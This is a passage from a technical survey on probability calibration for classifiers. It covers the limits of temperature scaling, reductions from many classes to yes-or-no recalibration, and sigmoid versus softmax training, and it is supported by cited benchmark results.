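That is only 0.006 better than temperature scaling, which suggests that most of this network's error came from uniform overconfidence. The extra flexibility helped far more on LeNet-5, where structured matrix scaling lowered log loss by 0.273 and temperature scaling lowered it by 0.134. Across 65 tabular datasets with seven models each, structured matrix scaling reduced log loss by an average of 0.0210, structured vector scaling by 0.0174 and temperature scaling by 0.0148. Plain matrix scaling increased log loss by 0.0642.

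### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling can only make all the predictions more extreme or all of them less extreme. Mattei and Loureiro show that, for a given input, of all the probabilities with the required entropy, the rescaled ones are closest to the original by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Temperature scaling is therefore a conservative correction for a network whose only fault is too much or too little confidence, but other faults need other recalibration functions.

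Temperature scaling can't change a binary classifier's score of 0.5, because the logit is 0 and dividing 0 by the temperature T still gives 0. In the earlier example, a classifier was trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then used where positives were four times as common as negatives. Its scores of 0.5 should become 0.8. Platt scaling can make this correction with an intercept of ln 4, or about 1.39.

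With more classes, temperature scaling is limited because it cannot change their ranking. The section on measurement described a classifier that gave classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when their true frequencies were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Temperature scaling always keeps B above C, so it cannot correct this error. Vector scaling with intercepts of 0, −1.10 and 1.10 recovers the true frequencies.

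Mattei and Loureiro warn that raising the temperature can also distort the overall predicted share of each class. Suppose a model gives half its cases a 0.99 chance of "yes" and the other half a 0.20 chance, so that it predicts 59.5% "yes" overall. At T = 2, these probabilities become 0.91 and 0.33. Both are closer to 50%, but the overall figure moves further from 50%, to 62.1%.

The fit fails if the calibration set contains no errors. Log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted function pushes every confidence towards 1. A small calibration set can easily contain no errors. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 cases in a row right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that recalibration can't increase confidence, or adding a mild penalty. A floor of 1 would be wrong for underconfident networks such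 as the ConvNeXt in the previous section, so a penalty is safer when it isn't known whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.

Temperature scaling can also fail when classes overlap. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) considers networks that fit their training labels perfectly, even in regions where two classes overlap and the correct label is partly random. Such a network can be as confident there as it is on clear cases, and temperature scaling applies the same temperature to both. The paper proves, under a further smoothness condition, that temperature scaling gets worse as the overlap grows, while a modified form of mixup training remains robust. Experiments with two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and with standard datasets with added wrong labels, showed the same decline, so in these cases calibration has to be improved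 during training.

Some of the other faults call for a more flexible function. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that keeps the predicted class for every possible input, so anything more flexible must either be nonlinear or sometimes change a prediction. They therefore recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers. The CalArena results on images weaken that advice, since structured matrix scaling changed some predictions there and raised average accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

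*Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) uses a nonlinear method that learns a lower and an upper limit for the probabilities by minimising the loss on validation data. For the hundred predictions, an upper limit of 0.84 would correct the worst group and leave the scores of 0.75 and 0.55 unchanged, whereas a temperature has to change all three. The limits preserve the ranking except for ties, which were rare in the experiments. But when the same limits apply to every class, they can't correct a top score that is too low.

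### Choosing a method

The benchmarks compared groups of datasets and did not look for exact cut-offs, so the sample sizes below are rules of thumb.

| Classes | Hundreds of calibration cases | Thousands or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Platt scaling on the logit | Quadratic scaling, beta calibration or a spline |
| 3 to about 10 | Structured vector or matrix scaling | Structured matrix scaling, or a spline for each class |
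| Tens to hundreds | Temperature or structured vector scaling | Structured matrix scaling |
| About 1,000 | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature or structured vector scaling |

For two classes, Berta and colleagues found that temperature, Platt and quadratic scaling performed about equally with few calibration cases, and that quadratic scaling performed best as the number grew. Platt scaling is the cautious choice for small samples because its intercept can also correct a wrong base rate. With 1,000 classes and a few hundred cases, most classes have no examples from which to learn a separate correction. Full matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, and the CalArena researchers found it too slow to fit even with penalties.

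Temperature scaling is the simplest safe choice at any size when the predicted class must not change, perhaps because a regulator has approved the classifier's decisions. Strong tabular models may need no recalibration. The developer can compare Brier scores before and after recalibration on the same fresh cases, and keep the original outputs unless the improvement is clearly larger than its standard error.

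## Reducing many-class calibration to yes-or-no problems

To use Platt scaling, isotonic regression or another two-class recalibration function on a classifier with K classes, a developer has to turn the classifier's output into one or more yes-or-no events. The several ways to do this differ in how much data they need and which probabilities they leave uncorrected.

### Why two outcomes are easier

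For a yes-or-no event, the recalibration function has one input and one output. Splitting 5,000 calibration cases into 15 equal-mass bins puts about 333 in each, enough to estimate a frequency near 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.02.

Full calibration concerns whole probability vectors. The K probabilities sum to one, so the vectors lie in a space of K − 1 dimensions, where few cases are close together. Suppose we allow only multiples of 0.1 as probabilities and count the possible vectors.

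| Classes | Possible vectors | Average cases per vector, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 455 |
| 3 | 66 | 76 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 5 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.05 |
| 100 | about 43 trillion | practically none |

Real predictions are less evenly spread. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas report that a ResNet-50 gave nearly 92% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence of at least 0.9, so most predictions lie close to a few near-certain probability vectors. Data are scarcest for uncertain predictions, where users most need the probabilities.

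Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that no test can avoid this scarcity in general. Suppose a test must accept any fully calibrated classifier and reject any classifier at a distance of at least α from calibration, each with probability at least 2/3. For large K, the test needs at least

n ≥ (c/α)^((K−1)/2)

labelled cases, where c is a fixed constant. The proof imagines a classifier whose predictions spread evenly over a huge set of probability vectors, all far apart. In one world, every label is a fresh random draw from the predicted vector, so the classifier is calibrated. In the other, each vector has a single label, drawn once and never changed, so the classifier is badly miscalibrated. Data from the two worlds look the same until some vector comes up twice. If the 43 trillion vectors in the table were equally likely, it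 would take nearly 8 million cases to have an even chance of one repeat.

This construction fails with two classes because scores on a line have close neighbours. Pooling neighbouring scores with different labels calibrates them and changes each score only slightly, whereas the vectors in the proof are too far apart to pool.

This is a worst-case result about checking calibration, and it doesn't rule out improving the calibration of whole probability vectors. Temperature scaling and structured matrix scaling can do this with a few thousand cases because they assume a formula for the correction instead of estimating a frequency at every vector. Binary reductions give up on calibrating the whole vector, which lets developers use more flexible correction functions and check the result.

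### Three reductions

Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox, and the animal is a dog. Each reduction turns this calibration example into different training pairs.

| Reduction | Pairs of score and outcome | Functions to fit |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest | (0.5, no) for cat, (0.3, yes) for dog, (0.2, no) for fox | One per class |
| Top-versus-all | (0.5, no) | One in total |
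| Top-label | (0.5, no), used only for images predicted as cat | One per predicted class |

One-versus-rest has four steps:

1. For each class k, pair every calibration case's probability p_k with "yes" if the case belongs to k and "no" otherwise.
2. Fit a binary recalibration function g_k to those pairs.
3. For a new case, compute g_k(p_k) for every class.
4. Divide by the total so that the results sum to one: q_k = g_k(p_k) / Σ_j g_j(p_j).

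Top-versus-all replaces the K questions with "is the predicted class right?":

1. Record the predicted class and the confidence for each calibration case.
2. Mark the case "yes" if the prediction was right and "no" if it was wrong.
3. Fit one function g to the pairs of confidence and outcome.
4. For a new case, keep the network's predicted class and report g(confidence).

The procedure never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. Gupta and Ramdas described it in 2021 for binary functions such as histogram binning. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, Le Coz and colleagues (2024) named it "top-versus-all", extended it to temperature and vector scaling, and tested it with up to 10,450 classes.

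For temperature scaling, the yes-or-no framing changes the loss to −ln s for a right prediction and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, where s is the confidence. Ordinary log loss is the same for right predictions, but for a wrong one it depends on the probability of the true class, so it lowers the confidence only indirectly. Le Coz and colleagues argue that the yes-or-no loss therefore pushes harder against any mistake made with confidence above 0.5, but this isn't true of every such mistake. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and a wrong top class, the slope of the yes-or-no loss with respect to the temperature T has size 1.94. The slope of the ordinary loss has size 1.70 if the second class is the true one, but 3.70 if the third is. A more dependable advantage is that the temperature no longer has to fit the probabilities of the other classes.

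Top-label recalibration comes from a more general scheme. Gupta and Ramdas observe that confidence, class-wise and top-label calibration each amount to a list of yes-or-no claims. Their scheme splits the calibration data in the way one would split test data to check those claims, and fits a binary function to each part. For top-label calibration, this means:

1. Sort the calibration cases by predicted class.
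2. Within each group, pair the confidence with whether the prediction was right.
3. Fit a separate function h_k to the cases predicted as class k.
4. For a new case predicted as k, report h_k(confidence).

Applied to class-wise calibration, the same scheme gives one-versus-rest without the final division.

### When an average hides the predicted class

An example adapted from Gupta and Ramdas shows why cases are separated by predicted class. Suppose a system diagnoses half its patients with flu and half with a cold, always with a confidence of 0.6.

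| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cold | 50% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Overall accuracy is 0.6, so confidence calibration holds exactly and top-versus-all would not change the scores. But only 20% of patients told "flu, 60%" have flu, while all of those told "cold, 60%" have a cold. ECE is zero when computed over all patients and 0.4 when computed separately for each diagnosis.

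A milder version occurs in real networks. When a ResNet-50 classified CIFAR-10 images with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, its average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. However, its accuracy was about 0.2 on images it assigned to one class and about 0.9 on images it assigned to another. Across four networks, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. Part of that difference is probably noise, because splitting the 10,000 test images by predicted class as well as by confidence leaves fewer in each bin.

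### One-versus-rest runs out of positive cases

In a one-versus-rest problem, only the members of one class count as "yes". With 1,000 equally common classes and 25,000 calibration images, each function has 25 positive cases and 24,975 negative ones.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, used 1,000 calibration cases for every dataset, so the number of positive cases per class fell as the number of classes rose. Some of their results, as ECE in percent, are:

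| Data and model | Positive cases per class, on average | None | Platt, one-versus-rest | Isotonic, one-versus-rest | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, boosted trees | 100 | 7.40 | 4.49 | 1.76 | 2.22 |
| MNIST digits, small network | 100 | 2.62 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 10 | 6.64 | 8.38 | 6.61 | 4.44 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | 4.41 | 8.75 | 27.24 | 3.41 |

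Both one-versus-rest methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, improved calibration with ten classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Platt scaling doubled the calibration error and isotonic regression multiplied it by six. Both also reduced accuracy so much that Wenger and colleagues considered them unusable on that dataset.

One remedy is to fit a single function for all the classes. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020) do this in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-Based Binning* by pooling the score-label pairs from every one-versus-rest problem. A thousand ImageNet images then give a million pairs, a thousand of them positive. The shared function maps a score of 0.3 to the same probability for a goldfish as for a minibus. This introduces some bias, but with so little data per class, the reduction in noise can matter more.

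On ImageNet, fitting a separate isotonic function for each class raised the ECE of an Inception-ResNet from 3.6% to 12.6% and cut its accuracy from 80.3% to 77.8%. Sharing one isotonic function across classes lowered ECE to 2.1% and kept accuracy at 80.2%. Sharing also helped Platt scaling and beta calibration, but their ECEs of 4.2% and 6.0% were still above the original 3.6%. When classes differ in frequency, Patel and colleagues share a function only among classes of similar frequency.

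They also redesigned histogram binning, placing the bin edges so that the binned scores retain as much information as possible about the labels. When each class had its own calibration function, equal-mass bins cut the Inception-ResNet's accuracy to 7.8%, while the redesigned bins kept it at 80.3%.

### Renormalising can undo the fit

Suppose the one-versus-rest functions for cat, dog and fox return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for an image. Each score can be right on average for its own class even though the scores add up to 1.2, because each function averages over a different group of images. Dividing the scores by 1.2 to make them sum to 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If 60% of the images with a cat score of 0.6 show cats, the new cat score is 0.1 too low.

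Gupta and Ramdas measured the effect of the division using histogram binning on four networks. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, class-wise ECE was 0.46% without recalibration, 0.50% after one-versus-rest binning with the division, and 0.28% after binning without it. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.22%, 0.23% and 0.16%. Omitting the division lowered class-wise ECE for all four networks on both datasets.

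Class-wise calibration errors look tiny when there are many classes because most of the predicted probabilities are close to zero and correct. Patel and colleagues found a class-wise ECE of 0.04% for the Inception-ResNet on ImageNet. It rose to 4.9% when they counted only predictions above the class's overall frequency.

Leaving out the division suits someone who wants to know about one class at a time, such as whether a scan shows a particular disease. It is less suitable for comparing the expected losses of several actions, because scores that sum to 1.2 are not a probability distribution. The division isn't always harmful. On CIFAR-100, one-versus-rest binning with the division had the lowest top-label ECE of any method in the study, 8.1% for the ResNet-50 compared with 11.8% for the original network.

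### Top-versus-all in practice

Le Coz and colleagues tested top-versus-all on four image datasets and four text datasets. The table compares one-versus-rest with top-versus-all for histogram binning and isotonic regression, and the ordinary loss with the yes-or-no loss for temperature scaling. All figures are ECE in percent, averaged over five random splits and over networks of the same type where there were several.

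| Data (classes) | Network | None | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | Convolutional | 1.77 | 1.06 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 0.68 | 1.20 → 1.25 |
| Yahoo Answers topics (10) | RoBERTa | 19.59 | 3.41 → 0.58 | 1.92 → 0.99 | 12.39 → 12.38 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | Convolutional | 6.04 | 9.56 → 1.02 | 5.33 → 1.38 | 4.65 → 2.96 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | ResNet | 15.26 | 7.49 → 0.55 | 3.05 → 0.79 | 2.65 → 1.89 |
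| ImageNet (1,000) | Vision transformer | 4.40 | 6.59 → 0.52 | 3.60 → 0.77 | 4.09 → 2.96 |
| ImageNet-21K (10,450) | Vision transformer | 6.27 | 7.89 → 0.12 | 2.14 → 0.22 | 8.92 → 6.55 |

The gains were largest for binning and isotonic regression with many classes, as expected if the shortage of positive cases was the main problem. A classifier that is right on 80% of 25,000 ImageNet images provides 20,000 positive cases and 5,000 negative ones for fitting the single function. Temperature scaling, which never had this shortage, improved by less on the image datasets with 100 or more classes and hardly changed on those with ten or fewer.

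Vector scaling needed a penalty that kept its multipliers near 1, in addition to the new loss. With both changes, its ECE for the ImageNet ResNets fell from 2.77% to 1.67%. The gains don't extend to every method. Dirichlet calibration sometimes diverged. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, it gave an ECE of 32% on ImageNet, and the new loss and penalty raised this to 68%.

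Histogram binning may look better here than it is, because ECE favours methods with few distinct scores, and Le Coz and colleagues used whichever kind of bins worked better in each case. They recommend histogram binning for the lowest calibration error, but suggest temperature scaling or isotonic regression for anyone who needs to rank predictions. Top-versus-all lowered the Brier score for most methods. It did not lower it for isotonic regression, which had the lowest Brier score overall, so the isotonic result is less impressive than its fall in ECE from 3.05% to 0.79% suggests.

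### The price of conditioning on the predicted class

Top-label recalibration can correct the flu and cold scores, but it divides the data among the predicted classes. Gupta and Ramdas prove that if every bin of every class holds at least k calibration cases, the expected top-label ECE of their histogram binning is at most about √(1/(2k)) for any data distribution. With k = 50 the bound is 0.1, and they recommend 50 to 150 cases per bin.

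Fifteen bins of 50 cases take 750 calibration cases for top-versus-all, regardless of the number of classes. Top-label binning needs 750 for each predicted class, or 75,000 for a hundred classes. The experiments had only 5,000, which gave about 33 cases per bin on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100. The results, as top-label ECE in percent, reflect this difference:

| Data | Network | None | Temperature | Top-label binning |
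|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 13.9 |

On CIFAR-10, top-label binning reduced the worst calibration errors much more than the average ones. For the ResNet-50, the largest error for any predicted class and bin fell from 0.315 to 0.107. On CIFAR-100, however, binning increased the average error for all four networks.

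Fixing the number of cases per bin, instead of the number of bins, avoids some of this overfitting. Gupta and Ramdas did this for a random forest that predicts forest cover types, using about 40,000 calibration cases. One rare class had only 183 of these cases, so it received a single bin because each bin needed at least 100. Its calibration error was similar to that of a class about a hundred times as common, but a single bin gives every prediction of the rare class the same confidence.

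### How the number of classes changes the ranking

Top-versus-all and top-label recalibration correct only the confidence. One-versus-rest produces a whole probability vector, so it is natural to compare it with functions designed for many classes. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues made this comparison using the Brier score of the whole vector, after dividing the one-versus-rest probabilities by their sum.

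On the tabular datasets with classical models, one-versus-rest splines won more often than structured matrix scaling, the best method designed for many classes, when the datasets had three classes. When the comparison also included datasets with four, five and six classes, structured matrix scaling clearly had the advantage.

The gap was much wider on the image benchmark, which includes CIFAR-100. The best one-versus-rest methods, splines and Platt scaling, finished far behind the structured methods and vector scaling. Of the one-versus-rest methods fast enough to run on ImageNet, all but Platt scaling on the logits made the network's predictions worse. Platt scaling, which has two parameters for each of the 1,000 classes, still did worse than temperature scaling, which has one parameter in total.

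The image and tabular benchmarks differ in more than the number of classes, so the size of the gap may partly reflect the kind of network. The comparison within the tabular datasets is cleaner evidence. One-versus-rest Platt scaling can still be sensible for a modest number of classes, because it ranked fifth on average across the three benchmarks that exclude ImageNet and ran about a hundred times faster than splines.

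None of this contradicts the results for top-versus-all, which CalArena did not test. Berta and colleagues note that their rankings could change if only the top class mattered.

### Decisions that need the other classes

When all mistakes are about equally serious, confidence alone is enough to decide whether to accept a prediction, send it to a reviewer or decline to answer. If the seriousness of a mistake depends on the true class, the decision requires more information.

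The three-class example from the section on measurement gave the top class, A, the right probability of 0.6, but gave class C 0.1 instead of 0.3. Top-versus-all would not change these predictions, because the confidence in A is already right. Suppose C is a dangerous disease, and that treatment carries a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 5. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of C is above 0.2. A doctor who relied on the predicted 0.1 would leave these patients untreated, with an average loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 each, whereas treating them all would give a loss of 1 each. One could split the remaining 0.4 differently between B and C, but the right split can't be determined from the top-versus-all data.

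Class-wise calibration would correct the probability of C, but it can still fail for groups of classes. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of someone who adds the probabilities for cat and dog to find out whether an image shows an animal. This sum can be wrong, as in the following example, where the two rows are equally common.

| Predicted for cat, dog, car, truck | True frequencies | Predicted animal | True animal |
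|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each class is calibrated when considered alone. For example, images with a cat probability of 0.3 show cats 10% of the time in the first row and 50% in the second, which averages to 30%. But the animal probability is 0.2 too high in the first row and 0.2 too low in the second.

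If the developer knows in advance that people will ask whether an image shows an animal, that question can be treated as one more yes-or-no problem. The developer adds up the animal probabilities for each calibration image and fits a single function that uses the total to predict whether the image shows an animal. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues tested a problem of this kind by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and machines.

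Handling every possible group of classes separately becomes impractical, since even ten classes can form 511 yes-or-no questions. Gopalan and colleagues propose a condition, projected smooth calibration, that keeps the summed probability close to calibrated for every group at once. For a fixed error tolerance α, the data and computing time needed to check this condition grow only as a power of the number of classes. But their bound on the exponent is proportional to 1/α, so halving the tolerance doubles the bound.

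## Training a classifier with yes-or-no outputs

The reductions in the previous section recalibrate the network's scores without changing the network. A developer can also build the yes-or-no questions into training by giving each class its own sigmoid output. This one-versus-rest arrangement adds almost no computation to training or prediction, because the K outputs share the rest of the network.

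### The two losses

For an example whose true class is y, the losses are

softmax loss = −ln [exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j)]

sigmoid loss = −ln σ(z_y) − Σ_{k≠y} ln(1 − σ(z_k))

The sigmoid loss adds up K yes-or-no log losses, one for each class. The answer is "yes" for the true class and "no" for the other K − 1. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 with the first class true, the softmax loss is 0.41 and the sigmoid loss is 0.13 + 1.31 + 0.69 = 2.13. Most of the sigmoid loss comes from the two wrong classes, whose sigmoid outputs of 0.73 and 0.50 are far above their target of 0. Subtracting 1 from every logit leaves the softmax loss at 0.41 but lowers the sigmoid loss to 1.32.

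The sigmoid and softmax losses are both proper. If inputs of some kind belong to three classes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a network that perfectly minimised either loss would assign the classes those probabilities. The sigmoid outputs would then sum to one without being normalised. Any difference in calibration must therefore come from imperfect training or from inputs unlike the training data.

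### Room for "none of these"

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes receives a picture of a bus and produces the logits −3, −5 and −5. Applying a sigmoid to each logit gives scores of at most 0.05. Softmax gives "cat" 0.79, because it depends only on the differences between logits, and the cat logit is 2 higher than the others. The logits 5, 3 and 3 would also give 0.79. Softmax probabilities must sum to one across the known classes, even when none of them fits.

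Sigmoids have the opposite problem at the other end of the scale. With logits of 5, 3 and 3, they score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95, although an image can belong to only one class. If the highest sigmoid serves as the confidence, it will be 0.99 for an image that the network can hardly tell apart from two other classes. Wójcik, Grela and colleagues (2022), in *SLOVA*, propose multiplying each class's "yes" by every other class's "no":

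score for class k = σ(z_k) × Π_{j≠k} (1 − σ(z_j))

The table compares four ways of turning logits into a confidence. The first row uses the logits of the ideal network with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Logits | Softmax | Highest sigmoid | Highest sigmoid divided by the sum | Highest "yes" times the other "no"s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41, −0.85, −2.20 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| −3, −5, −5 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
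| 5, 3, 3 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.002 |

The product is low both when no class fits and when several do, but it is too low on ordinary inputs, where it turns a correct 0.60 into 0.38, so Wójcik and colleagues recalibrate it afterwards. Dividing by the sum keeps the 0.60 but raises the bus's score back to 0.78, so normalised sigmoid outputs can no longer indicate "none of these". Applying softmax to logits from sigmoid training has the same problem and also makes the ideal network overconfident.

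### Whether a single yes-or-no output is calibrated

A one-versus-rest network amounts to K yes-or-no classifiers, so its calibration depends partly on how well calibrated such classifiers are, and the older evidence on that is encouraging. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) trained ten kinds of model on eight yes-or-no tasks, such as telling the letter O from the rest of the alphabet, with 4,000 training cases per task. The neural networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely, and only the forest-cover task seemed to gain a little from recalibration. On average, Platt scaling and isotonic regression made the networks' probabilities slightly worse.

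These diagrams make the networks look somewhat better calibrated than they generally were, because the researchers trained networks of many sizes and plotted the best-calibrated one for each task. They also trained no many-class networks for comparison, so the other models in the study are better evidence about binary framing. On the same yes-or-no tasks, boosted trees and support vector machines gave scores too far from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent within each class, gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Having only two outcomes did not make those models well calibrated, so it is unlikely to be the only reason the networks were.

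In theory, even the simplest yes-or-no classifier is overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression with d input features and n training cases. The example in the section on deep classifiers failed because a sigmoid had the wrong shape for the data. Bai and colleagues instead assume that the model is exactly right, so that the true chance of "yes" is σ(w·x) for some list of weights w. They prove that when the fitted model predicts a probability p above 0.5, the actual frequency is lower by about

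C_p × d/n

where C_p is positive and doesn't depend on d or n. By symmetry, predictions below 0.5 are too low.

The cause is random error in the fitted weights, which has two effects. Each weight's error is small, but the squared errors add up over d weights, so the fitted list of weights tends to be longer than the true one (in the geometric sense) and to point in a slightly different direction. The extra length makes the logits too large. The wrong direction means that cases with the same prediction have different true logits. If z is the fitted logit and θ is the angle between the true weights w and the fitted weights ŵ, then

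true logit = (‖w‖ / ‖ŵ‖) cos θ × z + ‖w‖ sin θ × noise

where the noise follows a standard bell curve. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted ones have length 1.2, and cos θ is 0.9. A prediction of 0.9 has a fitted logit of 2.20. The average true logit for such cases is 2.20 × 0.9 / 1.2 = 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The spread around that average lowers the frequency a little further, to 0.83, because the sigmoid flattens out as it rises, so cases above the average gain less than cases below it lose.

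The theorem makes restrictive assumptions: the inputs follow independent bell curves, training uses no penalty on large weights, and n and d both grow while their ratio stays fixed at a small value. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical theory applies, and the error is about equally likely to go in either direction. A penalty generally reduces the overconfidence if it shortens the weight vector without turning it too far from the true direction. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* also deals with yes-or-no labels and reaches a more favourable conclusion, which is compatible with this one because it assumes a penalty.

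In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 cases, logistic regression was overconfident throughout, and the errors closely matched the theory. Bai and colleagues also fitted a five-class version to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the 3,072 pixel values as features. It was overconfident both on the real labels and on artificial labels drawn from a model of the form that the regression assumes. Yes-or-no outputs are therefore not automatically calibrated, though these results don't show that they are worse than softmax. Bai and colleagues also constructed an output function that produces underconfidence because it curves the opposite way from the logistic function near zero, but it does so only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

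### A direct comparison on ImageNet

With a thousand classes, each image is a positive example for one sigmoid and a negative example for the other 999. If all the logits start at 0, every class scores 0.5 and the initial loss is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, nearly all of it from the negatives. Early training would then mostly push every score down. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by starting each class's intercept at −ln K, where K is the number of classes, so that every class began with a probability of about 1/K. With a thousand classes, the initial loss is then about 7.9, and 6.9 of that comes from the positive class.

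Another remedy is to give the negatives less weight, but this changes what the scores mean. Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*, multiply the loss for each negative by 1/(K − 1), with an adjustment for unequal class sizes. With ten equally common classes, a class that is right half the time then gets a sigmoid output of 0.9. They undo the distortion after training with

corrected score = s / [s + (K − 1)(1 − s)]

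which turns 0.9 back into 0.5, and then normalise the corrected scores across classes. They prove that the result approaches the true class probabilities as the data grow, under standard assumptions. (Their full method also trains on artificial images, which the proof doesn't cover.)

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, tuning the settings for each. They measured calibration on three networks per loss, before and after temperature scaling on about 50,000 held-out images. They divided the sigmoid outputs by their sum.

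| Measure | Softmax | Sigmoid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Log loss | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.037 |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.003 |

Before recalibration, the sigmoid loss reduced ECE by 40%. After temperature scaling, a little over a quarter of the difference in ECE and less than a tenth of the difference in log loss remained. The remaining log loss difference of 0.003 could be noise, since the reported uncertainty on each log loss is 0.002. Most of the sigmoid networks' advantage therefore came from a better overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling can give a softmax network without retraining it. Temperature scaling alone lowered the softmax networks' ECE to 0.027, a larger reduction than switching to the sigmoid loss produced.

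The "none of these" mechanism can't explain the advantage that did appear, because normalising the outputs removes it, and every test image belonged to one of the thousand classes. A softmax network trained with label smoothing also had an ECE of only 0.016 without recalibration, lower than the sigmoid networks' 0.044. (Temperature scaling, which minimises log loss, raised that ECE to 0.044.)

The choice of loss also affects accuracy and how well the network's features work on new tasks. The sigmoid networks had an accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the softmax networks, over eight networks each. But when Kornblith and colleagues froze the networks and fitted simple classifiers to their internal features, softmax features worked better on most new tasks. On a dataset of car models, for example, accuracy was 60.3% with softmax features and 56.1% with sigmoid ones. The difference disappeared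 when they fine-tuned the whole network on the new task.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

The case for sigmoids should be stronger when inputs differ from the training data. In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) trained matching networks with softmax and sigmoid losses and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images distorted at five strengths. For the sigmoid networks, they used the highest output as the confidence, without normalising the outputs. Accuracy was similar for the two losses, but the sigmoid networks had lower ECE under distortion, especially when it was strong. The softmax networks had no temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of this gain they would have matched after recalibration.

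They also tried a version that measures distance. It learns a centre for each class and scores an input by how far its internal representation lies from that centre:

score for class k = 2 / (1 + exp(distance to centre k))

The score is 1 at a distance of 0 and 0.09 at a distance of 3, so an input far from every centre gets a low score for every class. This version had the lowest ECE on distorted CIFAR images, but had difficulty matching softmax's accuracy on ImageNet. Padhy and colleagues suspect that a batch of training images contains too few examples of each of the thousand classes to locate the centres well.

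Padhy and colleagues measured how well confidence separated images that belong to one of the classes from images that belong to none, and reported the results as AUROCs.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Sigmoid | Sigmoid with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
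| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Sigmoids helped a great deal with ten classes but hardly at all with a hundred. The distance version did worst in every row, partly because it gives low scores both to unfamiliar images and to familiar images that it misclassifies. Giving misclassified images low scores makes it harder to detect unfamiliar ones, but may be useful for rejecting likely errors.

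On a text task with 150 kinds of customer request, ordinary sigmoids were about as well calibrated as softmax on familiar inputs, with an ECE of 0.078 compared with 0.079. The distance version had a lower ECE of 0.052 but was less accurate than softmax (88.9% compared with 90.2%).

The modest results with sigmoids are less surprising given how the networks are trained. A sigmoid network can give every class a low score, but ordinary training data never requires it to, because every example belongs to one of the classes. Wójcik and colleagues analyse what happens very far from the data in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As an input grows in a fixed direction, each logit goes to plus or minus infinity, so each sigmoid approaches 1 or 0. If the two limits are equally likely for each class, independently of the other classes,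 the chance that all K sigmoids approach 0 is only 1/2^K. With ten classes, the highest sigmoid would approach 1 more than 99.9% of the time, so sigmoids would be no safer than softmax that far from the data.

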